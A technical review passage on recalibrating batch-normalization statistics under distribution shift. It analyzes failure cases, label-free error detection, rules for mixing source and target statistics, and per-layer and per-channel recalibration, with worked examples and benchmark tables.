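Suppose a channel's activations follow a normal distribution with variance 1 within each class, centered at −2 for the negative class and +2 for the positive class. A classifier that splits them at zero gets 2.3% of each class wrong. The two classes are equally common in the source data, but seven eighths of the target images are negative. The distribution within each class is unchanged, so the classifier's error with source statistics is still 2.3%.

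But the overall mean has fallen from 0 to ⅞ · (−2) + ⅛ · 2 = −1.5. To restore the source mean, recalibration adds 1.5 to every activation, which moves the center of the negative class to −0.5. About 31% of that class now falls on the wrong side of zero. Matching the variance as well doesn't change this percentage, because it only stretches the activations around zero, where the boundary lies.

The same calculation for other mixes shows that a mild imbalance costs little:

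| Share of negative images | Center of the negative class after matching the mean | Error on the negative class (%) | Overall error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −2.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 60% | −1.6 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| 75% | −1.0 | 15.9 | 11.9 |
| 87.5% | −0.5 | 30.9 | 27.0 |
| 100% | 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Recalibration also moves the boundary in the wrong direction. If seven eighths of the images are negative, a classifier should require stronger evidence to label an image positive, so the best boundary is at about +0.5. Recalibration adds 1.5 to every activation, which is equivalent to moving the boundary to −1.5.

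Burns and Steinhardt recalibrated a network on CIFAR-10-C images from only some of the ten classes, while the network could still predict any of them. Accuracy fell as they removed classes, from 83.6% with all ten to below 50% with only one. Keeping the source statistics in the deepest layers prevented most of the loss.

Data from a single class are an extreme case of a changed class mix. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) tested a wider range by resampling the target data in 14 image, text and tabular datasets to shift the class frequencies by varying amounts. On the image datasets, small shifts had little effect on the recalibrated network's accuracy. At the two most severe settings, the recalibrated network was often less accurate than the unadapted one.

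They also tested a two-step repair. The first step uses the network's own predictions to draw equal numbers of target images from each predicted class, so that the statistics come from a roughly balanced sample. The second estimates how common each class really is and multiplies the network's probabilities by those estimates. Averaged over 11 image datasets and all class mixes, accuracy was 68.9% without adaptation, 69.7% with recalibration, 70.8% with balancing and 70.9% with both steps. The differences are small partly because many of the mixes changed the class frequencies only slightly. When the frequencies had changed most, recalibration with both steps often beat every other method in the study.

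The repair raised the recalibrated network's accuracy from 89.2% to 92.9% on CIFAR-10 and its variants, but it barely helped on FMoW, a set of satellite images labeled by land use. Recalibration had lowered accuracy on FMoW from 69.0% to 65.5%, and the two steps together brought it to 65.6%. Balancing relies on the predicted classes, so it may work poorly where many predictions are wrong. Some of the loss on FMoW may also have causes other than class frequencies.

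### A change in part of the image

All positions in a channel share one mean and one variance, so when a shift changes some positions, recalibration changes the normalization of all of them. Suppose a channel has only two positions. Activations at the left position are centered at 2 for the negative class and 6 for the positive class, with variance 1 within each class. Activations at the right position are centered at 4 for both classes and contain no information about the label. The classifier uses only the left position, with a threshold at 4, and has an error of 2.3%. Then something covers the right side of every image, so the activation at the right position is always 0.

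The left position has not changed, so the classifier would still work with source statistics. But the mean over both positions has fallen from 4 to 2, and recalibration maps it back to 4. The negative class is centered at the target mean, so recalibration centers it on the boundary. Half of that class is then misclassified, and the overall error rises to 25%. The variance over all the values also changes, from 3 to 6.5. (Burns and Steinhardt give 1 and ½ because they leave out the differences between classes and between positions.) With either pair of variances, half of the negative class is misclassified, because rescaling stretches or shrinks the activations around their mean without moving the mean.

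In the experiment, a black border covered a quarter of each image's width on every side, so only the central quarter of the area remained.

| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, source statistics | 94.8 | 63.8 |
| Black border, source statistics | 65.0 | 22.6 |
| Black border, target statistics | 52.5 | 11.8 |

The border alone lowered accuracy a lot, and recalibration lowered it further. Burns and Steinhardt looked at the activations to see why. In some channels the border produced lower activations than a normal image would, and in others it produced higher ones. In both cases, matching the mean distorted the activations in the center, where the object was.

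A user who notices a border can usually crop it off before estimating the statistics. Shadows, glare and partly blocked lenses are harder to remove. Schneider and colleagues mention dirt on a factory camera as a case that suits recalibration, but it could cause this failure if it covered only one corner of the lens.

### A different mix of images within a class

A class can also contain distinct kinds of images, such as cars by day and cars by night. Suppose the negative class consists of two equally large groups in the source data, with activations centered at −9 and −1, each with variance 1, and the boundary is at zero. In the target data, the group at −9 makes up three quarters of the class. The images in each group look the same as before, and the class is just as common.

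With source statistics, this shift is helpful. Fewer images lie near the boundary, so the error on the class drops from 7.9% to 4.0%. But the mean of the class has moved from −5 to −7, and its variance from 17 to 13. Recalibration restores the old values by turning each activation x into

(x + 7) · √(17/13) − 5

This moves the group at −1 to about +1.9, across the boundary. About 95% of that group is now misclassified, and the error on the whole class rises to 24%. Burns and Steinhardt simplify by normalizing the negative class on its own. In a real network, the layer would pool both classes, so the size of the effect would also depend on the positive class.

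### Training images that differ from test images

Recalibration can lower accuracy even when the target data come from the same distribution as the training data. In one experiment, recalibrating on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 92.8%.

Data augmentation, which randomly alters training images so that a network learns to ignore irrelevant differences, causes the drop in accuracy. Burns and Steinhardt's CIFAR-10 network was trained on images padded with four black pixels on each side and then cropped back to 32 by 32 pixels at a random position. If every position is equally likely, an average training image is about 13% black padding, while test images have none.

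In one channel of the first normalization layer, the padding produced a spike of activations around 0.5. The spike disappeared on test images, which lowered the channel's mean, so recalibration raised all the other activations, although the network had already been handling unpadded images well. Burns and Steinhardt treat this as a change in the mix of cropped and uncropped images, but the padding also resembles the black border because it lies along the edges.

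Their remedy is to apply the training augmentation to the target images while estimating the statistics, and then to predict on the unaltered images.

| Accuracy (%) | Source statistics | Target statistics | Target statistics estimated with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8 | 92.8 | 94.8 |
| TinyImageNet | 63.8 | 60.3 | 64.0 |
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 75.6 | 76.0 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 72.3 | 83.6 | 86.7 |
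| TinyImageNet-C | 24.7 | 40.1 | 41.8 |
| ImageNet-C | 38.1 | 46.9 | 43.3 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 63.2 | 60.9 | 63.8 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 7.1 | 10.2 | 8.4 |

The remedy removes almost all of the accuracy loss on clean images and improves results on the two smaller corruption benchmarks. However, it lowers accuracy on Stylized ImageNet and on ImageNet-C, where the 3.6-point drop cancels about 40% of the gain from recalibration.

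Burns and Steinhardt do not explain these exceptions, but the type of augmentation probably matters. ImageNet networks usually train on random regions of an image, often small ones, enlarged to a fixed size. In *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2019), Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues calculated that objects therefore appear, on average, 0.80 times as large in testing as in training. Enlarging a region of a corrupted image also makes the noise coarser and the blur wider, so statistics from such regions would describe a different corruption from the one in the test images. On CIFAR-10, the random crop moves the image without enlarging it, so noise and blur keep their size. The effect of enlargement on corruption would also explain why the remedy works on ImageNet-V2, whose photographs have no added corruption.

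Wu and Johnson stress that the data used for training, estimating the statistics and evaluation should be consistent. Augmentation makes complete consistency impossible because the training images then differ from the test images. A user has to choose whether the estimation images should resemble the training images or the test images. Based on the table, the right choice seems to depend on both the augmentation and the shift.

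The mismatch may also contribute to the small accuracy losses that Guha Majumdar and Saha found on mild corruptions, such as 0.8 points for the slightest change in brightness. They did not test for an augmentation mismatch, and the losses could also come from noise in estimating statistics on 200 images at a time.

### Detecting a failure without labels

As Burns and Steinhardt noted, a user may be unable to tell whether a shift is uniform. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a more general limit. Knowing the exact distributions of the labeled source data and the unlabeled target inputs is not enough to work out an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy. That also requires assumptions that determine how labels depend on inputs in the target data. Assuming pure label shift is enough, and so is assuming pure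 covariate shift if the target inputs stay within the range of the source inputs. But the same unlabeled data can fit both assumptions, which generally imply different accuracies.

Suppose a channel's value is −1 for every cat and +1 for every dog, cats and dogs are equally common, and the classifier splits them at zero. In the target data, half of the values are +1 and half are +3. A new camera may have added 2 to every value, in which case the images at +1 show cats. Or all the images may show dogs, half of them from a breed that activates the channel more strongly. In both cases, the mean has risen by 2 and the variance is unchanged, so recalibration subtracts 2 from every value.

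| What happened | Accuracy with source statistics | Accuracy with target statistics |
|---|---|---|
| A new camera added 2 to every value | 50% | 100% |
| All the images show dogs | 100% | 50% |

Nothing computed from the unlabeled values can distinguish the two cases. For example, the distance between source and target statistics, which Schneider and colleagues used to predict error, is the same in both.

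Label-free estimates can still be useful if shifts in practice are more predictable than this. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold on source data so that the share of predictions above it equals the network's accuracy, then estimate target accuracy as the share of target predictions above the same threshold. Their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. In the cat and dog example, however, the method would predict 100% accuracy for both versions of the network, because every value is at least as far from the boundary as in the source data.

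Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, developed an alarm for networks that keep adapting during use. It marks predictions as uncertain if their confidence is below a threshold chosen on labeled source data. In simplified form, the alarm relies on this inequality:

target error ≥ share of target predictions marked uncertain − share of source predictions marked uncertain but correct

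If the threshold marks 50% of target predictions, and 10% of source predictions were marked but correct, the target error is at least 40%. The alarm goes off when this lower bound, with an allowance for chance, exceeds the source error by more than a chosen tolerance.

In most tests the alarm worked well. Under severe noise on ImageNet-C, it went off within 25 steps for every adaptation method, and it stayed silent on unshifted images. But the inequality can fail if the shift makes the network uncertain about many answers it still gets right, and checking for this requires target labels. Schirmer and colleagues also tested methods that update weights, not recalibration alone. Their alarm shows that the error is too high, but not whether returning to the source statistics would reduce it.

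The augmentation mismatch is easier to detect because a user can recalibrate on labeled, held-out source images and see whether accuracy drops. If it does, part of the change in statistics comes from how the images were prepared.

### Should recalibration be the default?

Schneider and colleagues conclude that recalibration "should always be used" when a vision system is likely to encounter shifted data. Burns and Steinhardt doubt its value where safety is at stake, and suggest that training networks to have more robust features may work better for unforeseen shifts.

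Schneider and colleagues' advice to always recalibrate is too strong. It rests mainly on ImageNet-C, where each test set has the same number of images from every class and a single corruption throughout, which excludes most of the conditions under which recalibration fails. They also found no improvement on ImageNet-V2 and almost none on shuffled corruptions.

Burns and Steinhardt designed the single-class test and the black border to make recalibration fail, so these experiments show that large drops in accuracy are possible, but not that they are common. The augmentation mismatch is more typical of ordinary use, and it lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.5 to 3.5 points. Recalibration is a reasonable default for a fixed camera and a stable mix of classes. If the class mix is unknown or likely to change, the source statistics are safer until someone has tested recalibration on labeled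 target images.

Such a check can use few labeled images, because only images on which the two versions of the network disagree help show which is more accurate. Suppose the recalibrated version is right on 70% of the images that exactly one version gets right. In a random sample of 25 such images, it would be right on more than half about 98% of the time.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, automated this kind of check. Their controller, PORTAL, requests a few labels and chooses among several versions of a network's predictions for each batch. One version combines recalibration with averaging predictions over the image and its mirror image. When PACS images arrived grouped by class, that version had 22.6% accuracy, compared with 50.9% for the unadapted network and 51.3% for PORTAL. On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, where recalibration usually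 helps, always using the recalibrated version gave 79.7% accuracy, and PORTAL gave 79.3% with about 612 labels over the 15 corruptions.

The labeled images have to be representative of those the network will later classify. Zhang and colleagues show that if the sampling is biased enough to favor the worse version of the network, labeling more images sampled the same way makes the wrong choice more certain.

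## How should source and target statistics be mixed?

Recalibration can average the source and target statistics instead of replacing the source statistics completely. Averaging makes recalibration usable with very few target images, and often improves accuracy even when target images are plentiful. The best weights depend partly on the number of target images, but not as simply as the best-known rule implies.

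### Source statistics as imaginary samples

Schneider and colleagues weight the two sets of statistics by sample size:

mean = N/(N + n) · μ_s + n/(N + n) · μ_t

variance = N/(N + n) · σ_s² + n/(N + n) · σ_t²

Here n is the number of target images, and μ_t and σ_t² are the estimates from them. The user chooses the prior strength N, the number of imaginary samples that the source statistics count for. Setting N to 0 gives the target statistics alone, and a very large N amounts to no recalibration. With N = 16, the target statistics get 6% of the weight with one target image, 50% with 16 images and 86% with 100.

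With N = 16, a single image has one seventeenth of the weight, yet it lowered the mCE of a standard ResNet-50 from 76.7 to 71.4. That is more than a third of the gain from using all 50,000 images. With N = 1, a single image gave an mCE of 117.8, which is worse than AlexNet. Four ResNet-50 networks with more robust training also improved with a single image, by 2.5 to 3.9 points. The best N was 16 for three of them and 32 for the AugMix network.

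Schneider and colleagues recommend an N between 8 and 128 when there are fewer than 32 target images. With 100 or more, they suggest trying N = 0 first because it is simpler. They used labels to choose their own N, picking the value that gave the lowest error on the four ImageNet-C corruptions set aside for tuning.

### Deriving the best prior strength

To support this range, Schneider and colleagues analyze a single channel. They assume that its target activations are independent draws from a normal distribution, and ask how far the mixed statistics will be from the true target statistics. In this subsection, μ_t and σ_t² stand for the true values. The expected squared Wasserstein distance lies between two bounds, L and U:

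L = (σ_t − √v)² + N²(μ_t − μ_s)² / (N + n)² + nσ_t² / (N + n)²

v = (Nσ_s² + (n − 1)σ_t²) / (N + n)

U = L + σ_t⁵ · (n − 1) / (2(N + n)²) · ((Nσ_s² + qσ_t²) / (N + n))^(−3/2)

The first term of L is the error in the standard deviation. The second is the error from keeping part of the source mean, and the third is the error from estimating the target mean with n samples. The extra term in U allows for chance variation in the estimated variance, and q is a low percentile of the chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

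The two terms for the mean are enough to find a best N. Write d for the shift μ_t − μ_s. Their sum is

(N²d² + nσ_t²) / (N + n)²

Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

Nd²(N + n) = N²d² + nσ_t²

The terms N²d² cancel, which leaves Nnd² = nσ_t². Dividing by nd² gives

N = σ_t² / d²

The best prior strength N is therefore the target variance divided by the squared shift of the mean, regardless of the number of target samples n. With this N, the expected squared error is σ_t² / (N + n), so including the source mean helps exactly as much as adding N target samples would.

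| Shift of the mean, in target standard deviations | Best N |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 100 |

When the shift is small, the source mean is a good estimate, and improving on it takes many target samples. The recommended range of 8 to 128 for N corresponds to shifts of about 0.35 to 0.09 standard deviations. In the earlier one-channel example, the mean moved from 2 to 4 and the target standard deviation was 0.5, so the best N is 0.25 / 4, or one sixteenth, which means the source mean is almost worthless.

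Users do not know the true shift, and estimating it from the same small batch is misleading. If there is no shift, N should be infinite. But the mean of eight samples will still differ from the source mean by chance, and the squared difference averages σ_t² / 8. Putting that average into the formula gives N = 8 instead of infinity.

The derivation also treats activations as independent, but neighboring positions in an image tend to have similar values. Suppose a channel has m positions and any two of them have correlation ρ. The mean over one image then has variance σ_t²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m), which should replace σ_t² in the formula if n and N are numbers of images. For a shift of 0.1 standard deviations and 3,136 positions, the best N is 0.03 images if the positions are independent, 20 if ρ is 0.2, and 100 if all positions in an image have the same value.

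The simplified calculation leaves out the variance terms and the way errors in one layer affect the next. It also assumes that statistics closer to the target values give better predictions. Channels shift by different amounts, so a single N is a compromise. Some later methods learn a separate weight for each channel.

Kimura arrives at nearly the same rule by minimizing the expected squared error of the mixed mean. If M is the number of source samples and k is a correction for skewness, the best source weight is

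(σ_t²/n − k) / (d² + σ_s²/M + σ_t²/n)

When M is very large and k is zero, this equals N/(N + n) with N = σ_t² / d², as above. The skewness correction is new but hard to justify. The expected squared error of a weighted average of two independent means depends only on its bias and their variances, not on skewness. The recommended weight also changes with the units, because doubling all activations multiplies the variances by four but the correction by eight. Kimura reports no experiments. The paper gives an upper bound on the adapted network's expected loss, but this bound is the unadapted network's loss plus a positive amount, so it cannot show that mixing helps.

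### The best N was not constant

If the derivation described real networks well, one value of N would be best for every number of target images. Schneider and colleagues tested many combinations on ImageNet-C, using powers of two for both numbers. These are the results for the standard ResNet-50:

| Target images | mCE with N = 1 | mCE with N = 16 | Lowest mCE | Best N | Target weight at the best N |
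|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8 | 71.4 | 71.4 | 16 | 6% |
| 2 | 98.1 | 69.6 | 69.6 | 16 | 11% |
| 4 | 81.1 | 67.5 | 67.5 | 16 | 20% |
| 8 | 71.6 | 65.6 | 65.0 | 32 | 20% |
| 16 | 66.8 | 64.3 | 63.3 | 32 | 33% |
| 32 | 64.5 | 63.4 | 62.2 | 64 | 33% |
| 64 | 63.3 | 62.8 | 61.7 | 128 | 33% |

The best N rose from 16 to 128, and the best target weight leveled off at about a third. Including the variance terms of L does not explain this, because the N that minimizes L also approaches a constant as n grows.

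With 64 images and N = 128, the mCE was 61.7, slightly lower than the 62.2 from all 50,000 images without mixing. Statistics from 50,000 images contain almost no noise, so mixing in the source statistics must do more than reduce noise. It may also reduce the mismatch with the learned weights that You and colleagues describe. Another possible factor is random cropping during training, which affects the source statistics independently of the corruption.

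A small change to the derivation allows for this. Suppose the best mean for accuracy lies only a fraction c of the way from the source mean to the target mean. If the target statistics get weight w, the expected squared distance from that best mean is

(w − c)²d² + w²σ_t²/n

This is smallest at

w = c · n / (N + n), with N = σ_t² / d² as before

The target weight still grows with n, but it never exceeds c. With c = 0.35 and N = 5, the formula gives target weights of 6%, 22% and 32% for 1, 8 and 64 images, close to the best values in the table. This is weak evidence for the formula, because it has two adjustable numbers and was fitted to only one table. Still, the formula separates two reasons for keeping source statistics: noise, which matters less with more images, and mismatch, which remains.

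### Two formulas for the variance

Schneider and colleagues average the two variances. But if someone really pooled N source samples with n target samples, the variance of the pooled set would also reflect the distance between the two means. With α = n/(N + n) as the target weight, it is

(1 − α)σ_s² + ασ_t² + α(1 − α)(μ_t − μ_s)²

Lim and colleagues use this mixture formula in their method, TTN. The extra term is largest when the weights are equal, at a quarter of the squared difference between the means. The choice of formula matters a lot for large shifts in the mean, but hardly at all for a shift of a tenth of a source standard deviation, where the term adds at most 0.25% of the source variance.

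In the one-channel example, if N = 16 and n = 8, the target weight is one third. Assuming the eight images happen to give the exact target statistics, the mixed mean is 2.67, and the variance is 0.75 by averaging and 1.64 by the mixture formula. The last two columns show the layer's outputs for target activations before it applies the affine parameters. Ideally, these outputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

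| Statistics | Mean used | Variance used | Mean of the outputs | Standard deviation of the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Mixed, averaged variances | 2.67 | 0.75 | 1.54 | 0.58 |
| Mixed, mixture formula | 2.67 | 1.64 | 1.04 | 0.39 |
| Target | 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

The mixture formula gives the worse estimate of the target variance, which is 0.25, because it treats the distance between the means as spread even though the batch contains no source images. However, dividing by a larger number also shrinks the error left in the mean, so the outputs center on 1.04 instead of 1.54. It shrinks the differences between activations too, which makes them harder for later layers to distinguish. Which effect matters more will depend on the network and the shift.

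You et al. use a third version, which averages the standard deviations. In the example, this gives a standard deviation of 0.83, or a variance of 0.69. The resulting variance is never larger than the one from averaging variances. Comparing published mixing weights therefore requires knowing which formula each one is used with.

### Fixed weights

α-BN, from You and colleagues, gives the source statistics a weight of 0.9 for image classification and 0.7 for segmentation, whatever the batch size. Their α is this source weight, while Lim and colleagues use α for the target weight.

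Even a target weight of 10% improved accuracy on the domain-transfer datasets, where replacing the statistics completely had done harm:

| Accuracy (%) | Source statistics | Target statistics | α-BN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.2 | 57.9 | 77.8 |
| PACS | 85.3 | 83.7 | 87.9 |
| Office-Home | 66.5 | 63.9 | 68.4 |

The improvement over the source statistics was statistically significant on all four Office-Home transfers. On DomainNet, a larger dataset with six domains, accuracy rose only from 40.9% to 41.0%. In segmentation, the average score over seven transfers from computer-generated scenes rose from 28.7 to 38.0. The extra computation increased running time by 11%.

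With a batch of 64 images, a source weight of 0.9 is equivalent to N = 576, far above the range that Schneider and colleagues recommend for small batches. Mismatch is a more likely reason for such a high weight than noise alone, since You and colleagues found that target statistics still hurt performance on Office-Home with batches of 200. They justify weights of 0.9 and 0.7 with results on the same benchmarks they use to evaluate the method, so a new dataset may need a different weight.

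### What mixing does for small batches

Lim and colleagues compared the methods at different batch sizes, using a WideResNet-40-2 and the highest corruption severity. Source statistics gave an error of 18.3% on CIFAR-10-C and 46.8% on CIFAR-100-C.

| Batch size | CIFAR-10-C error (%): target statistics only | Rule with N | α-BN | CIFAR-100-C error (%): target statistics only | Rule with N | α-BN |
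|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 39.3 | 36.6 | 39.7 |
| 64 | 15.0 | 12.3 | 13.8 | 40.2 | 36.9 | 39.9 |
| 16 | 17.1 | 12.9 | 13.9 | 44.0 | 38.2 | 40.0 |
| 4 | 26.3 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 59.1 | 41.2 | 41.3 |
| 2 | 35.7 | 15.8 | 15.2 | 80.7 | 43.3 | 42.7 |
| 1 | 90.0 | 16.1 | 15.5 | 99.0 | 44.0 | 45.6 |

With target statistics alone, the network needed more than 4 images to do better than it did with source statistics. With one image it did no better than guessing, probably because normalizing an image by its own statistics gives every channel the same average for every image. If a channel normally responds more strongly to trucks than to cats, that difference disappears.

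Both forms of mixing beat the source statistics at every batch size, even with one image. The rule with N did better than α-BN on batches of 16 or more, where it can give the target statistics more weight. On batches of two, α-BN was slightly better on both datasets. Even at batch size 200, where noise should be small, the rule with N had 2.3 points less error than pure target statistics on CIFAR-10-C.

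### Schedules that change the weight over time

When images arrive one at a time, the weight can change as the network processes more of them. DUA, which Mirza, Micorek and colleagues introduced in *The Norm Must Go On* (2022), starts from the source statistics and updates a running average with each target image. The momentum λ, the weight of the new image, shrinks over time. For image number k it is

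λ = 0.1 · 0.94^k + 0.005

Early images therefore change the statistics quickly, and later ones only refine them. The source statistics keep about 45% of the weight after ten images and 17% after 50. The constant 0.005 keeps the average moving, and without it the weight of the source statistics would never drop below about 20%. But once λ has settled near 0.005, replacing half of the old average takes about 140 images, so the statistics would adjust slowly to a sudden change of camera.

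A running average pools information from many images, so its noise falls even if each batch is tiny. Schneider and colleagues report that a running average over target images came close to the result with the full dataset, even at a batch size of one.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Skeleton-Guided Progressive Test-Time Adaptation for Thin Curvilinear Structures*, use a schedule without a running average. Their method, ProgBN, takes the target statistics from the current image only and gives them the weight

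√n / (√n + τ)

Here n is the number of images processed so far, and τ controls how fast the weight grows. The weight reaches one half at n = τ². With τ = 1, it is 50% for the first image and 91% for the hundredth. With τ = 5, it is 17% for the first image and 67% for the hundredth.

In ProgBN, the estimate does not become more precise as n grows, because the hundredth image supplies no more activations than the first. Jang and colleagues instead justify the schedule by the affine parameters, which their full method also updates by one gradient step per image. These parameters initially fit source-normalized features, so the source statistics should dominate at first, and the target statistics can dominate later as the parameters adapt. In one experiment, pure target statistics did worst early in the stream but later overtook a mix dominated by source statistics.

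They also compared ways of mixing source and target statistics without gradient updates, on networks that trace blood vessels in retinal images or roads in aerial images. The Dice score is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their sizes, and higher is better.

| Dice score (%) | Retina, same imaging technique | Retina, different technique | Roads |
|---|---|---|---|
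| Source statistics | 53.5 | 37.7 | 61.4 |
| Statistics of the current image | 63.0 | 41.0 | 50.2 |
| Rule with N | 57.0 | 44.7 | 63.6 |
| α-BN | 61.4 | 43.2 | 61.3 |
| ProgBN | 64.1 | 47.1 | 62.8 |

ProgBN scored highest on both retinal groups, but the proposed explanation cannot account for that because the affine parameters stayed fixed in this comparison. The settings may have contributed, since Jang and colleagues used τ = 1 for the retina and τ = 5 for roads but ran the competing methods with the settings from their original papers. A fixed weight chosen separately for each group might have narrowed the gap. Mixing has also helped in other medical segmentation tasks and with biosignals, though the best weight varies.

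### Does an equal mix contradict the rule?

Dip and Etemad (2026), in *SPeaR*, found that the best weight on the target statistics did not depend on batch size. They tried weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 with batches of 4, 16, 64 and 256 images. An equal mix gave the lowest error at every batch size on both CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C.

If N were constant, the best target weight would rise with the number of target images n. With N = 16, it would be 20% for 4 images, 50% for 16, 80% for 64 and 94% for 256. The weights tested were coarsely spaced, so the true optimum could lie anywhere between about 25% and 75%. But a weight in that range requires an N between n/3 and 3n, which is at most 12 for 4 images and at least 85 for 256. No single N satisfies both, so the result conflicts with a constant prior strength.

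It conflicts much less with the results of Schneider and colleagues, whose best N also grew with the number of images. In both studies, the best target weight for large batches stayed well below 1, at about a third on ImageNet-C and a half on the CIFAR sets, as the capped formula predicts if c takes those values. The studies differ mainly for small batches, where Schneider and colleagues found that the target weight should fall to 20% at four images and 6% at one. Dip and Etemad did not go below four images in this test, where noise matters most.

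Besides recalibrating, SPeaR adds a scale and offset for each channel at a few points in the network and trains them on the test images. These can correct some of the shift that remains after mixing the statistics, so the best mix for SPeaR may not be the best for recalibration alone.

Dip and Etemad also report that removing the mixing raised the error on CIFAR-10-C from 20.6% to 24.0%, which they interpret as a benefit of retaining source statistics. But when they removed both the mixing and the training objectives, the error was 43.1%, the same as for the unadapted network. Removing the mixing therefore seems to have left the source statistics in place, in which case the comparison shows the benefit of adding target statistics.

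For a few images with a shared corruption, the rule with N between 16 and 32 is a sensible starting point. For larger batches, the evidence favors keeping a substantial source weight instead of letting it shrink toward zero. The right weight depends on the shift. The best target weight ranged from about half on CIFAR-10-C to a tenth on Office-Home, and choosing it still requires some labeled target images.

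## Which layers and channels should be recalibrated?

Recalibrating every layer works well when the target data contain the classes in roughly the same proportions as the source data. If the proportions may differ, recalibrating only about the first half of the layers is safer, because the statistics of deep layers depend more on which classes are present. Giving each channel its own mixing weight can lower the error further, but the gain over one well-chosen weight is small on large batches, and finding the per-channel weights requires labeled source data.

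### Where the statistics change

In a pilot experiment, Li and colleagues found that the statistics of both shallow and deep layers differed between image collections. On Office-31, the divergence from Amazon to DSLR was 0.231 in a shallow layer and 0.050 in a deep one. From Amazon to webcam, the divergences in the two layers were similar, at 0.072 and 0.061. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, Schneider and colleagues found the largest distances between statistics in the early and late downsampling layers, which reduce the height and width of the feature maps.

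A deep layer's statistics can change because earlier layers pass on wrong values, so these distances do not show which layers to recalibrate. In the earlier two-layer example, the second layer's mean rose from 0 to 6, yet its source statistics fit again once the first layer used target statistics. To find out which layers matter, researchers have to recalibrate some and leave the others unchanged.

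### Recalibrating only some layers

Nado and colleagues recalibrated only the last normalization layer of a ResNet-20 and tested it on CIFAR-10-C. The network performed noticeably worse than when every layer used source statistics. They conclude that recalibrating the last layer cannot make up for the errors that build up in the layers before it.

The function that sets negative values to zero helps explain why. In the earlier one-channel example, it turns the standardized values −1, 0 and 1 into 0, 0 and 1. When the shifted channel keeps its source statistics, its values are 1.5, 2 and 2.5, and the function leaves them unchanged. If a later layer normalizes each set with its own mean and variance, the original set becomes −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41, while the shifted set becomes −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The first two values are equal in the original set but differ in the shifted set, and no new mean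 and variance can make them equal again.

This explains why recalibrating the last layer doesn't help, but not why it does harm. The target statistics may enlarge differences between already distorted features, which would make wrong predictions more confident.

In another experiment, Nado and colleagues built a ResNet-20 with a single normalization layer, placed just before the final classifier. Using target statistics in that layer kept most of the improvement in confidence calibration. This does not mean that recalibrating the last layer is enough in an ordinary network, because this network had no earlier normalization layers with outdated statistics and its weights were trained without them.

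In a network with 37 normalization layers, Burns and Steinhardt kept the source statistics in the last 1, 4 or 16 layers and recalibrated the rest. When they kept them in the last 16, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C stayed high even if all the target images came from one class. Keeping them in the first layers instead did not help. The pattern was similar on TinyImageNet-C, although the choice between first and last layers mattered less.

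The three experiments are compatible. Early layers need correcting because every later layer depends on their output. Once they are corrected, the later layers receive inputs closer to those from the source data, so their source statistics fit better. Recalibrating the later layers as well helps less, and is riskier if the class mix has changed.

### Why deep layers are more sensitive to the class mix

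A channel's variance is the sum of the variance within classes and the variance between the class means. Let r be the between-class share of this total, and suppose the classes are equally common. If a batch contains only one class, the channel's mean moves by about √r standard deviations, and its variance shrinks on average by a fraction r. An edge detector in an early layer might have r = 0.01, so its mean moves by only 0.1 standard deviations. In a deep channel with r = 0.5, the mean moves by 0.71 standard deviations and the variance falls by half.

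Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, measured the effect of depth by recalibrating a ResNet-26 up to a chosen layer, which they varied from 0 to 30. On clean CIFAR-10 images from only a few classes, accuracy fell slowly as they included the early layers and faster toward the end. Under severe Gaussian noise with all ten classes present, stopping between layers 8 and 15 gave much better accuracy than using the source statistics. With fewer classes, stopping there was much better than recalibrating the whole network and often better than using the source statistics.

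The study also identified the tenth of the channels in each layer that changed most. These channels overlapped more between a one-class batch and a batch of all ten classes in the early layers than in the later ones. But they could differ substantially between batches of airplanes and batches of cats throughout the network. A cutoff by depth will therefore miss some early channels that respond to particular classes, which is a reason to choose channels individually.

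### TTN: a learned weight for each channel

Lim and colleagues do not make an all-or-nothing choice. Their method, TTN, gives each channel its own weight α for the target statistics, between 0 and 1, and combines the variances with the mixture formula. It finds the weights before deployment, as follows:

1. Take 1,024 labeled source images and make an altered copy of each, for example by changing its colors, inverting them or turning the image gray.
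2. For each version of an image, compute the gradients of the classification loss with respect to every channel's γ and β. A gradient shows in which direction, and how strongly, training would adjust the parameter.
3. Compare the gradient g from the original with the gradient g′ from the copy, and average over the images: s = average of g · g′ / (|g| · |g′|). Each channel has one γ and one β, so as the formula is written, a term is 1 if the two gradients have the same sign and −1 if they do not. Rescale the results across the network so that they run from 0 to 1.
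4. Compute the channel's sensitivity, d = 1 − (s_γ + s_β) / 2, and use d² as its starting weight.
5. Train only the weights α on augmented, labeled source images. The loss adds a penalty for moving α away from d² to the usual classification loss.
6. Keep α fixed at test time.

If s_γ is 0.8 and s_β is 0.6, the sensitivity is 0.3 and the starting weight is its square, 0.09. If both are 0.2, the sensitivity is 0.8 and the weight is 0.64. Squaring widens the gap between sensitive and insensitive channels.

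TTN leaves all the network's original weights unchanged, but it needs labeled source data and an extra training phase, which took 30 epochs on CIFAR, so someone who has only the trained network cannot use it. At test time, TTN needs no computation beyond the statistics of each batch.

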